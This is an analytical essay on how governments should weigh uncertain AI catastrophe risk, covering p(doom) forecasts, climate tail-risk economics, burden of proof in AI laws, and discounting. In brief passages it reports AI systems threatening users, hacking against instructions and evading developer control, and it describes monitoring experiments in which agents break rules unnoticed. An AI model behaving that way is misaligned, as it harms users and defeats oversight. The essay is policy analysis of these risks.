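Among people who work on AI, a person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. The term became much more common in the autumn of 2026. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

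Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They argue that a probability needs evidence to support it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They see only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

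Forecasters usually base risk estimates on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers know how often similar drivers have crashed, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Even for a political surprise such as a country leaving the euro, forecasters can look at other broken treaties and failed negotiations. They have tried comparing human extinction from AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

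A forecaster without past cases can use theory. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the detective puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Estimates of asteroid risk also rely partly on theory. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control.

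That leaves trained judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to zero |
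| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to be persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. More recent surveys look similar. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports one from December 2024 in which the middle half of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%.

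In the most original part of their argument, they show that forecasters' track records cannot reveal the error that matters most in deciding whom to believe. Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict a great many events, and both know the true probability of each. F reports it, but G never goes below 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% event. The *Brier score* penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, G's penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, which chance differences on ordinary forecasts easily hide.

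If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of events fall below G's floor, ε = 0.01. Averaged over all events, the expected gap between the two Brier scores is on the order of ε³, while random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Detecting the gap therefore takes roughly 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it takes about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, which is still more than any human forecaster will ever make.

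The error greatly affects a cost-benefit analysis. At the regulators' value of $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A policy that removed 1% of that risk would be worth $8 trillion if the probability were 1%, and $800 million if it were one in a million. A government that relied on G's number would be willing to pay 10,000 times what the policy was worth, and could not detect the error from G's excellent record.

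Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who join AI safety groups tend to be worried already, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of her range. They leave aside reasons forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on high numbers.

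One of their readers pointed out a further problem. An estimate of climate damage can assume that nobody cuts emissions to prevent it, but it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems obey instructions anyway, in order to sell them. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates both with and without extra measures, but most people who state a p(doom) don't say which they mean. Some estimates may be low because the forecaster expects strict regulation, and citing those as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

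Forecasters are trying to get around part of the track-record problem. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters may happen often enough to test whose forecasts are good. So far, the systems have forecast a chance below 0.5% that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and below 5% by 2050. But skill at forecasting small disasters may not carry over to large ones. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line drawn through deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the kind people fear.

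### Reasons that citizens could accept

Governments often use unreliable numbers, so showing that p(doom) is unreliable is not enough to show that they must ignore it. To reach that conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The political philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that, on basic political questions, citizens should appeal to the conclusions of science only when those conclusions are not controversial.

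A strict version of this principle would have ruled out some good decisions. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans, nobody had detected any ozone loss and the forecasts were unstable. A manufacturer could reasonably have rejected any of the forecasts, but it could not so easily have rejected the chemistry, which anyone could check in a laboratory. So the principle can allow action when the size of a danger is in dispute, provided that the government can explain how the harm would happen. AI misuse meets that condition, but loss of control meets it less clearly because people also disagree about how the harm would happen.

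The principle is also one-sided as they state it. A developer who has to wait for permission loses some freedom, but so does a person who dies in an accident that the developer said would not happen. That person might reasonably have rejected the developer's belief that the system was safe. If only restrictions need a justification that everyone could accept, the developer can go ahead whenever the evidence is poor.

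Citizens can accept a reason for a policy without accepting a particular estimate of the risk. A government can argue in public, for example, that estimates from people who have studied the risk differ by a factor of a hundred, that the worst case is permanent, and that the rule would cost little. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a similar argument, since they want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible".

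That last condition is too strong, because no measure whose only purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe could meet it. They also claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but to know that a policy makes a danger worse, one needs some idea of how the danger works. A reader asked how they could know the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and their essay leaves the answer to a later one.

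### Fat tails in climate economics

Climate scientists can test their models, but one of the best-known arguments for strong climate policy, from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, depends on a part of the forecast that they can't test, the probability of extreme outcomes. In a *fat-tailed* probability distribution, these outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the expected loss, whereas in a thin-tailed one their probability falls so fast that an analyst can ignore them.

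Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted two standard probability curves to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. To match the evidence of the time, he set both curves to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
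| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

Suppose that warming of 10°C or more would cost $1,000 trillion, several years of world output. The expected loss from that possibility is $14 trillion on the fat-tailed curve and $700 million on the thin-tailed one. An economist who chooses the thin-tailed curve, perhaps only because it is familiar, gives the worst case almost no weight in the analysis.

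The tail matters only if the damage is also severe. Weitzman complained that the usual formula put the loss from 10°C of warming at just 19% of world output. If the economy grew at 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as now instead of 55 times, which hardly seems catastrophic. He acknowledged that the formula was not designed for such temperatures. He also called any attempt to assign probabilities above 4.5°C, including his own, "little more than conjectural speculation".

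Weitzman had earlier proved a more drastic result, the *dismal theorem*, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which argued that uncertainty of this kind can matter more than the choice of discount rate. In a simplified version, each tenfold fall in people's consumption is ten times less likely than the last but hurts ten times as much, so every step down adds the same amount to the expected loss. If there is no lowest step, the expected loss is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer.

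In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of curve matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The total is finite if each step down is twenty times less likely but only ten times as bad, or if there is a limit to how bad things can get. According to *Once In A Centillion Years*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of his later work, how much to spend then depends on people's attitude to risk, the probability of the event and society's ability to use new knowledge to prevent it. That last factor matters more now because the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, and 10°C looks less likely than it did in 2011.

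The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz side with Weitzman on the main issue. They told The Intercept that climate change carries extreme risks whose probabilities nobody should pretend to know, and they criticized Nordhaus's models on this ground. Cowen's contrast is therefore too simple. Climate science has tested models of warming, but respected economists also argue for stronger climate policy because of extreme outcomes whose probabilities no model has established.

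Daniel Raimi, who studies energy policy, applied the argument to AI in a 2026 article for the magazine Resources. He says he doesn't know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but he thinks even a small chance is enough for policymakers to start building guardrails. He calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the danger is also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years instead of decades. He wants Congress to write rules on whether and how companies may release the most powerful models.

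Raimi is right that if the fat-tail argument is respectable for climate, nobody can dismiss it for AI merely because the tail is a guess. But Weitzman had more evidence. Measurements and models fixed the middle of his probability curve, and he could use physics to identify what might happen beyond it, such as the release of methane from thawing ground. AI risk has no agreed middle from which to extend a tail. Saying that a catastrophe is possible does not show that the curve is "fat-tailed", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

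The argument is also harder to apply to AI because, as Raimi says, the benefits could be massive. A government that slows AI down might delay cures for diseases that kill millions, and if it counts unlikely disasters, it should count unlikely benefits too. There is still a case for caution, since humanity could recover from a delayed cure but not from extinction. But the small chance of disaster supports rules that preserve most of the benefits more strongly than it supports a long halt.

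### Doubting both, or only one

A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal applies the same scepticism to climate change and AI. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating what they see as the real risks of climate change from the environmental movement's apocalyptic claims. They ask of AI, as they did of climate change, how disaster would actually happen and which assumptions produce the precise-looking numbers. They acknowledge that they have no special expertise in AI.

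In the Breakthrough Journal essay, they use a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, as an example. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could end humanity by secretly making huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong test, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived, and governments already know a good deal about preventing one.

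This is useful advice, and it passes Alexander's check for a double standard. The essay is less convincing on the evidence. It finds no clear sign of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares the alarming incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. But Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, so that incident is more like a prototype leaving the test range and hitting someone's house, which would be alarming even though the aircraft was a prototype.

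The essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both for a model that helps someone make a bioweapon and for one that hacks a website against instructions. These are different failures, but a company can try to prevent both.

Someone can also doubt one danger and accept the other. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject claims of an imminent AI apocalypse but take climate change seriously, and they see the reckless rush to build ever more computing capacity as the bigger threat. They trace the high estimates of doom to the expectation that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Their position is consistent if the evidence for that expectation is much worse than the evidence for warming, because they would then be applying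 the same standard to both.

### Deciding without a model

Without a model of a risk, nobody can calibrate a policy precisely. A minister choosing between a $1 billion licensing scheme and a $100 billion one needs to know the size of the risk to within about a factor of ten, and estimates of p(doom) differ by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that someone who wants to stop AI development cannot justify doing so by quoting a percentage. She has to defend the argument behind that percentage, step by step, to the people a halt would harm.

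People who want no rules at all are also relying on an estimate of the probability. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion loss, the $50 million reporting rule was worth having at any probability above 0.05%. Anyone who opposes the rule because the danger is too remote is claiming that the probability is lower than that, and they can't support that claim if they also say that nobody can estimate the risk. They could still argue that the rule wouldn't work.

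It is also easier to study whether a rule would work than how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. Researchers can run a thousand AI agents under a monitoring system, count how many break the rules unnoticed, then change the monitoring and run them again. They can't rerun history to see how often AI destroys civilisation. They would have to check the results against what happens outside the laboratory, especially as models learn to recognise tests. But the results would be the kind of data Cowen asked for, and a government could use them without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

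## Who should bear the burden of proof when AI rules are written?

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. He said that AI rules had to be based on empirical evidence, and the bill's critics in Congress had said much the same.

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. They would also have had to publish safety protocols and submit to outside audits, as The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reported. Before training a model, they would have needed a way to shut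 it down completely, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Google, the open-source developer Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the state's AI bill, SB 1047, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). A coalition letter published by the trade group NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model covered by the bill to cause mass casualties.

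Representative Zoe Lofgren made the most detailed objections, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. She also pointed out that the bill tied legal liability to tests and official guidance that did not exist yet. She doubted that any entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time.

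In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work and miss a small, specialised one that was more dangerous. He warned that this might make the public feel safer than it was. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, though he did not say what such an analysis would have to find.

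Lofgren mainly wanted evidence of the danger, while Newsom mainly wanted evidence that the rule would reduce it. Further proof that AI is dangerous would not have met Newsom's objection. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but a poorly targeted rule can do both.

The bill's supporters applied a lower standard of evidence. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" in their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), noting that it did not make companies apply for a licence. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Weighing likely benefits against costs is the ordinary standard of cost-benefit analysis, and it does not require evidence that the harm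 has already happened.

### More proof for more committal policy

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard. They did not define "highly committal", but this rule is consistent with the break-even probability, which rises with a policy's cost. They presented the rule as a middle way between strong regulation of extreme risks and no regulation.

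They also wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older technology such as a search engine. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that he could easily have found online, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. This is a good test for misuse, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by a tenth of a percentage point. If regulators compare each model with the last one, no single increase looks serious, but together the models raise the chance by one percentage point. For loss of control, there is no older technology to compare with, so all of the risk is marginal.

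One useful proposal is a blueprint that sets out in advance how policy should respond to possible findings. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices make weapons might still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can.

In 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others went further, recommending that governments require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices. They also recommended that governments protect outsiders who test models in good faith. A researcher who gets around a model's safeguards to measure how easily people could misuse it may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and can lose access or face legal action. The group also wants governments to help scientists form a consensus, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, although it expects this to be hard while AI researchers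 remain so divided.

### Rules that produce evidence

In reply to the 2024 essay, Casper and colleagues argued that a high standard of evidence can keep evidence scarce, because companies choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so other researchers could not learn from it.

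Some researchers argue that the existing evidence on AI risk is skewed. It is easier to check whether a model insults an ethnic group than whether it quietly associates that group with worse jobs, so the first problem gets fixed sooner. Researchers in a few rich countries also tend to study the forms of discrimination they know, and may overlook others, such as caste discrimination in India. A record of success can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier to discount the warnings.

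Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while *process* rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that will produce the missing evidence.

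SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Its audits and published protocols would have produced evidence, while its shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases would have restricted developers. Lofgren's complaint about missing evidence applies more strongly to the restrictions. She did support one process rule, the whistleblower protections.

The paper lists 15 objectives for governments, none of which depends on first agreeing which AI risk matters most.

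| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks |
| Documentation | Registration of the most advanced models; basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring reports after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Public access to redacted documents; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
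| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain each had one in force, which was a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions the paper covered let courts compare developers' documents.

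Most of the list is about making companies write things down, because lawyers often advise them not to record the dangers of their products. An injured customer's lawyer can obtain those records and use them in court, so a company that looks hard for problems can end up worse off than one that doesn't look. If every developer has to document its risks, none can gain an advantage by staying ignorant.

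Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the 15 objectives would burden developers. They reply that process rules burden them far less than restrictions do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. The second objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the disclosures persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

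The second reply is convincing, but the first understates the burden on developers. If documents change behaviour because they can be used in court, the requirement to write them exposes developers to lawsuits as well as paperwork. A large company can bear that more easily than a small one. This supports exempting small developers, but not waiting for better evidence.

Trial lawyers distinguish the *burden of production*, the duty to put evidence before the court, from the *burden of persuasion*, the duty to convince it. The two can fall on different sides. Process rules make developers produce the evidence, which is reasonable because they have it, but the government must still persuade people that a restriction is justified. Separating these duties resolves much of the dispute between the two groups of researchers, especially since the 2025 recommendations also include mandatory disclosure.

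### Is the tobacco comparison fair?

Casper and colleagues also make an argument about motives by asking readers to guess the sources of three anonymous quotations. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 2024 letter about AI by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and one from Fred Singer's article against drastic action on climate. Each speaker or writer asks for better evidence before the government acts, and the quotations are hard to tell apart.

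However, people can demand more proof when the evidence is very different. For smoking, that demand had already been met by 1965. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, that the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and that the tobacco companies' own research agreed. The companies still lobbied successfully for a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous", and fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Nobody has shown that Lofgren had comparable evidence about AI in 2024 and concealed it. She also wanted action on the AI harms she considered proven, whereas the tobacco industry tried to avoid action altogether.

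The comparison is just as unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues place in the same broad camp. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt estimates of extinction risk because of an argument about forecasting, and who benefits from that argument doesn't affect whether it is right. Casper and colleagues warn against treating the camp as one-dimensional or taking its members' words out of context, but a guessing game with anonymous quotations encourages readers to do both.

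Their point about conflicts of interest is stronger. Five of the 2024 essay's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the essay did not disclose those ties. The 2025 recommendations did list such ties. Martin Casado, who argued that governments should understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing rules, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Readers should know about these interests when authors ask the government to wait, though the interests don't make the arguments wrong.

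Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did, and AI developers likewise know more about theirs. *The California Report* uses the histories of both industries to argue for transparency and outside checks, but states that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups are trying to escape what the International AI Safety Report calls the *evidence dilemma*. The 2025 edition, in a passage that *The California Report* quotes, says that governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all, particularly if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

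Newsom commissioned *The California Report* when he vetoed SB 1047, and the working group published it in June 2025. It responds to the dilemma by accepting more kinds of evidence than harms that have already happened, including simulations, tests in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and comparisons with past cases. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

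The nuclear weapons example supports a narrower claim than the report's argument requires. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do because the physics is well understood and governments have tested more than two thousand of them. There is no comparable theory for predicting loss of control of AI, so such predictions deserve less confidence, even if regulators agree to count them as evidence.

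The report's history of the internet is a better guide. Engineers designed its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By then the weaknesses were already hard to remove, and the internet became a commercial network with many of them still in place. Waiting for damage before fixing them made the repairs more expensive. But early rules can also be hard to undo, as Europe's rules on GM crops showed, so the report recommends that governments keep updating the thresholds in their AI laws.

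The evidence also changed quickly after the veto. By May 2025 Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, in effect placing the burden of proof on itself. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field, and OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. High scores on such tests do not show that anyone could carry out an attack, but Lofgren's remark about "little scientific evidence" was already much less accurate than nine months earlier.

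Legislatures move slowly compared with AI development. New York's lawmakers passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. A legislature that waits for firm evidence before it starts drafting will be regulating systems that no longer resemble the ones that were studied.

### Does the law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to any threat to humanity's existence. Human rights law also requires states to protect the right to life, which can mean preventing a danger as well as refraining from killing. Together, they argue,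 these rules mean that a state cannot use scientific disagreement about the probability of extinction as an excuse for inaction.

Each step can be challenged. States and courts dispute whether the precautionary principle binds countries that have not accepted it in a treaty. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide the question in a case about hormones in beef, and in 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea found only a "trend" towards making it binding. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

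Climate litigation also suggests that courts would want better evidence than AI researchers can supply. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated a group of older women's right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated their right to life. The judges relied heavily on IPCC findings that governments had approved. Someone who sued over extinction from AI would have no equivalent scientific consensus to cite.

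Even if the obligation exists, it does not settle how much a state must do. A government could say it had met its duty by requiring incident reports, while Druzin and colleagues might want much more.

Cass Sunstein objected to the principle itself in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. If a government blocks a new drug until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest. A halt to AI development could likewise let a less careful country take the lead, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid the halt too.

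This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks developers should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. It is a much smaller problem for the weaker principle in the Rio Declaration, which still requires governments to consider whether a measure is worth its cost. Sunstein himself accepts a limited form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments also count the costs of the precautions.

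In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a cautious approach that gives extra weight to a policy's worse outcomes but still gives some weight to the better ones. In a simple version of her theory, a policy's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, rather than the probability itself.

Suppose a new technology will either bring a gain of $100 billion or cause a loss of $200 billion, a difference of $300 billion. If the chance of success is 90%, the ordinary expected value is a gain of $70 billion. Buchak's method, which here squares the chance of success, gives −200 + 0.81 × 300, a gain of $43 billion. If the chance of success is 70%, the ordinary expected value is a gain of $10 billion, but her method gives −200 + 0.49 × 300, a loss of $53 billion. A government using her method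 would forbid the technology only in the second case, whereas one that looked only at the worst outcome would forbid it in both. The method needs probabilities, which people disagree about for AI, but it shows that a cautious rule can still take into account the benefits lost by forbidding a technology.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to produce evidence. On 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and they cannot retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing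 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California therefore treats a harm that nobody has yet observed as sufficient reason to require disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and follows California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers in Illinois have considered going further than California. In June 2025, *The California Report* described proposals in Illinois and New York to have an outside party audit developers every year, so that the public would not have to rely on a company's own claims about what its framework achieves.

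The European Union's AI Act requires more. Anyone who wants to sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must first show that it complies with the act. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to test their models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Druzin and colleagues object that the act does not directly address extinction, but the EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

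| Law | Evidence developers must produce | Limit on releasing a powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety protocols, tests and audits | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Safety framework and incident reports | None, apart from the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None, apart from the developer's own framework |
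| EU AI Act (2024) | Tests, risk assessments and incident reports | Developer must reduce systemic risks; regulators can order a withdrawal |

None of these laws requires developers to prove to a regulator that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do for new drugs. SB 1047 would not have required this either, since the state would have had to prove in court that a developer had broken the law. The EU comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, but it does so for hiring software and similar products, whose harms are already documented.

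The American laws also lack the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2024. SB 53 makes a developer explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer chooses the threshold, and the law does not specify what the state will do if the reports show the danger is growing.

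## How much less should a harm count because it comes later?

The break-even formula compares what a policy costs now with a loss that may be decades away. To make the two comparable, economists reduce the later sum by a *discount rate*, a percentage for each year of delay. This is compound interest run backwards. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $105 in a year, so $105 next year is worth $100 today, and $100 next year is worth $95.24. If a harm of size H will happen in t years and the yearly rate is r, its present value is

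H / (1 + r)ᵗ

The choice of discount rate makes little difference over a few years, but over a century it can determine whether a policy is worthwhile. The Cato Institute gives the example of $100 trillion of climate damage in 100 years that spending $10 trillion today could prevent. At a rate of 2%, the damage has a present value of about $14 trillion, so the spending is worthwhile. At 3%, the present value is about $5 trillion, so the spending costs more than the damage it would prevent.

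### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists later drew from his work a formula for the discount rate, now called the *Ramsey rule*:

r = δ + ηg

The letter g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes. Eta, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Delta, δ, is *pure time preference*, the part of the discount rate that counts wellbeing for less only because it comes later.

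Forecasters can estimate growth, but η and δ are partly ethical choices. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a way to find one's own η. The reader imagines moving money in a leaky bucket from someone who has £50,000 to someone who has £20,000. A reader who thinks the transfer is worth making with a loss of up to 40% is committed to an η of about 0.55. A limit of 60% implies an η of 1, and a limit of 80% implies about 1.75.

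The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. He called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using his own model, favoured cuts that started small and grew. Both men attributed most of their disagreement to the discount rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of a $1 trillion harm in 100 years |
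|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Nordhaus's discount rates vary a little between sources. The Cato Institute reports a pure rate of time preference (δ) of 1.5% and a total discount rate of 5.5% from his 2007 reply to Stern, while Greaves lists 1% and 5% for his 2008 book.

The same harm counts 53 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. δ accounts for the smaller part of this gap, although most of the ethical argument has been about it. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's δ and kept his own η and g, his present value would have fallen from $249 billion to $63 billion, a factor of four. The remaining factor of 13 comes from how fast the two economists expected people to get richer (g) and how much less they thought a harm counts when it falls on richer people (η).

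### Later people may be richer

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today. With an η of 2, an extra dollar will do them about a fiftieth as much good as it would do people today. Hardly anyone objects in principle to discounting for this reason, since it is also a reason to tax the rich more than the poor.

The Ramsey rule uses an average, but many of the people whom climate change hurts will live in poor countries, and some of them may be poorer than the people who would pay to prevent it. A high η would then be a reason to do more for them. Climate change or something else could also make later people poorer than we are, in which case g would be negative and a later dollar would count for more than one today.

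Anyone who chooses a high η to justify discounting the future must also accept what it implies about redistribution today. Nordhaus had suggested that Stern's other figures would fit market interest rates if η were 3. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Stern and a colleague replied that an η of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of the resources even if more than 99% of it were lost, and asked whether Nordhaus wanted transfers on that scale. Estimates of η based on British income tax are about 2 for the early 1970s and 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s, but the method assumes that the government wanted every taxpayer to make an equal sacrifice.

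### Money can be invested

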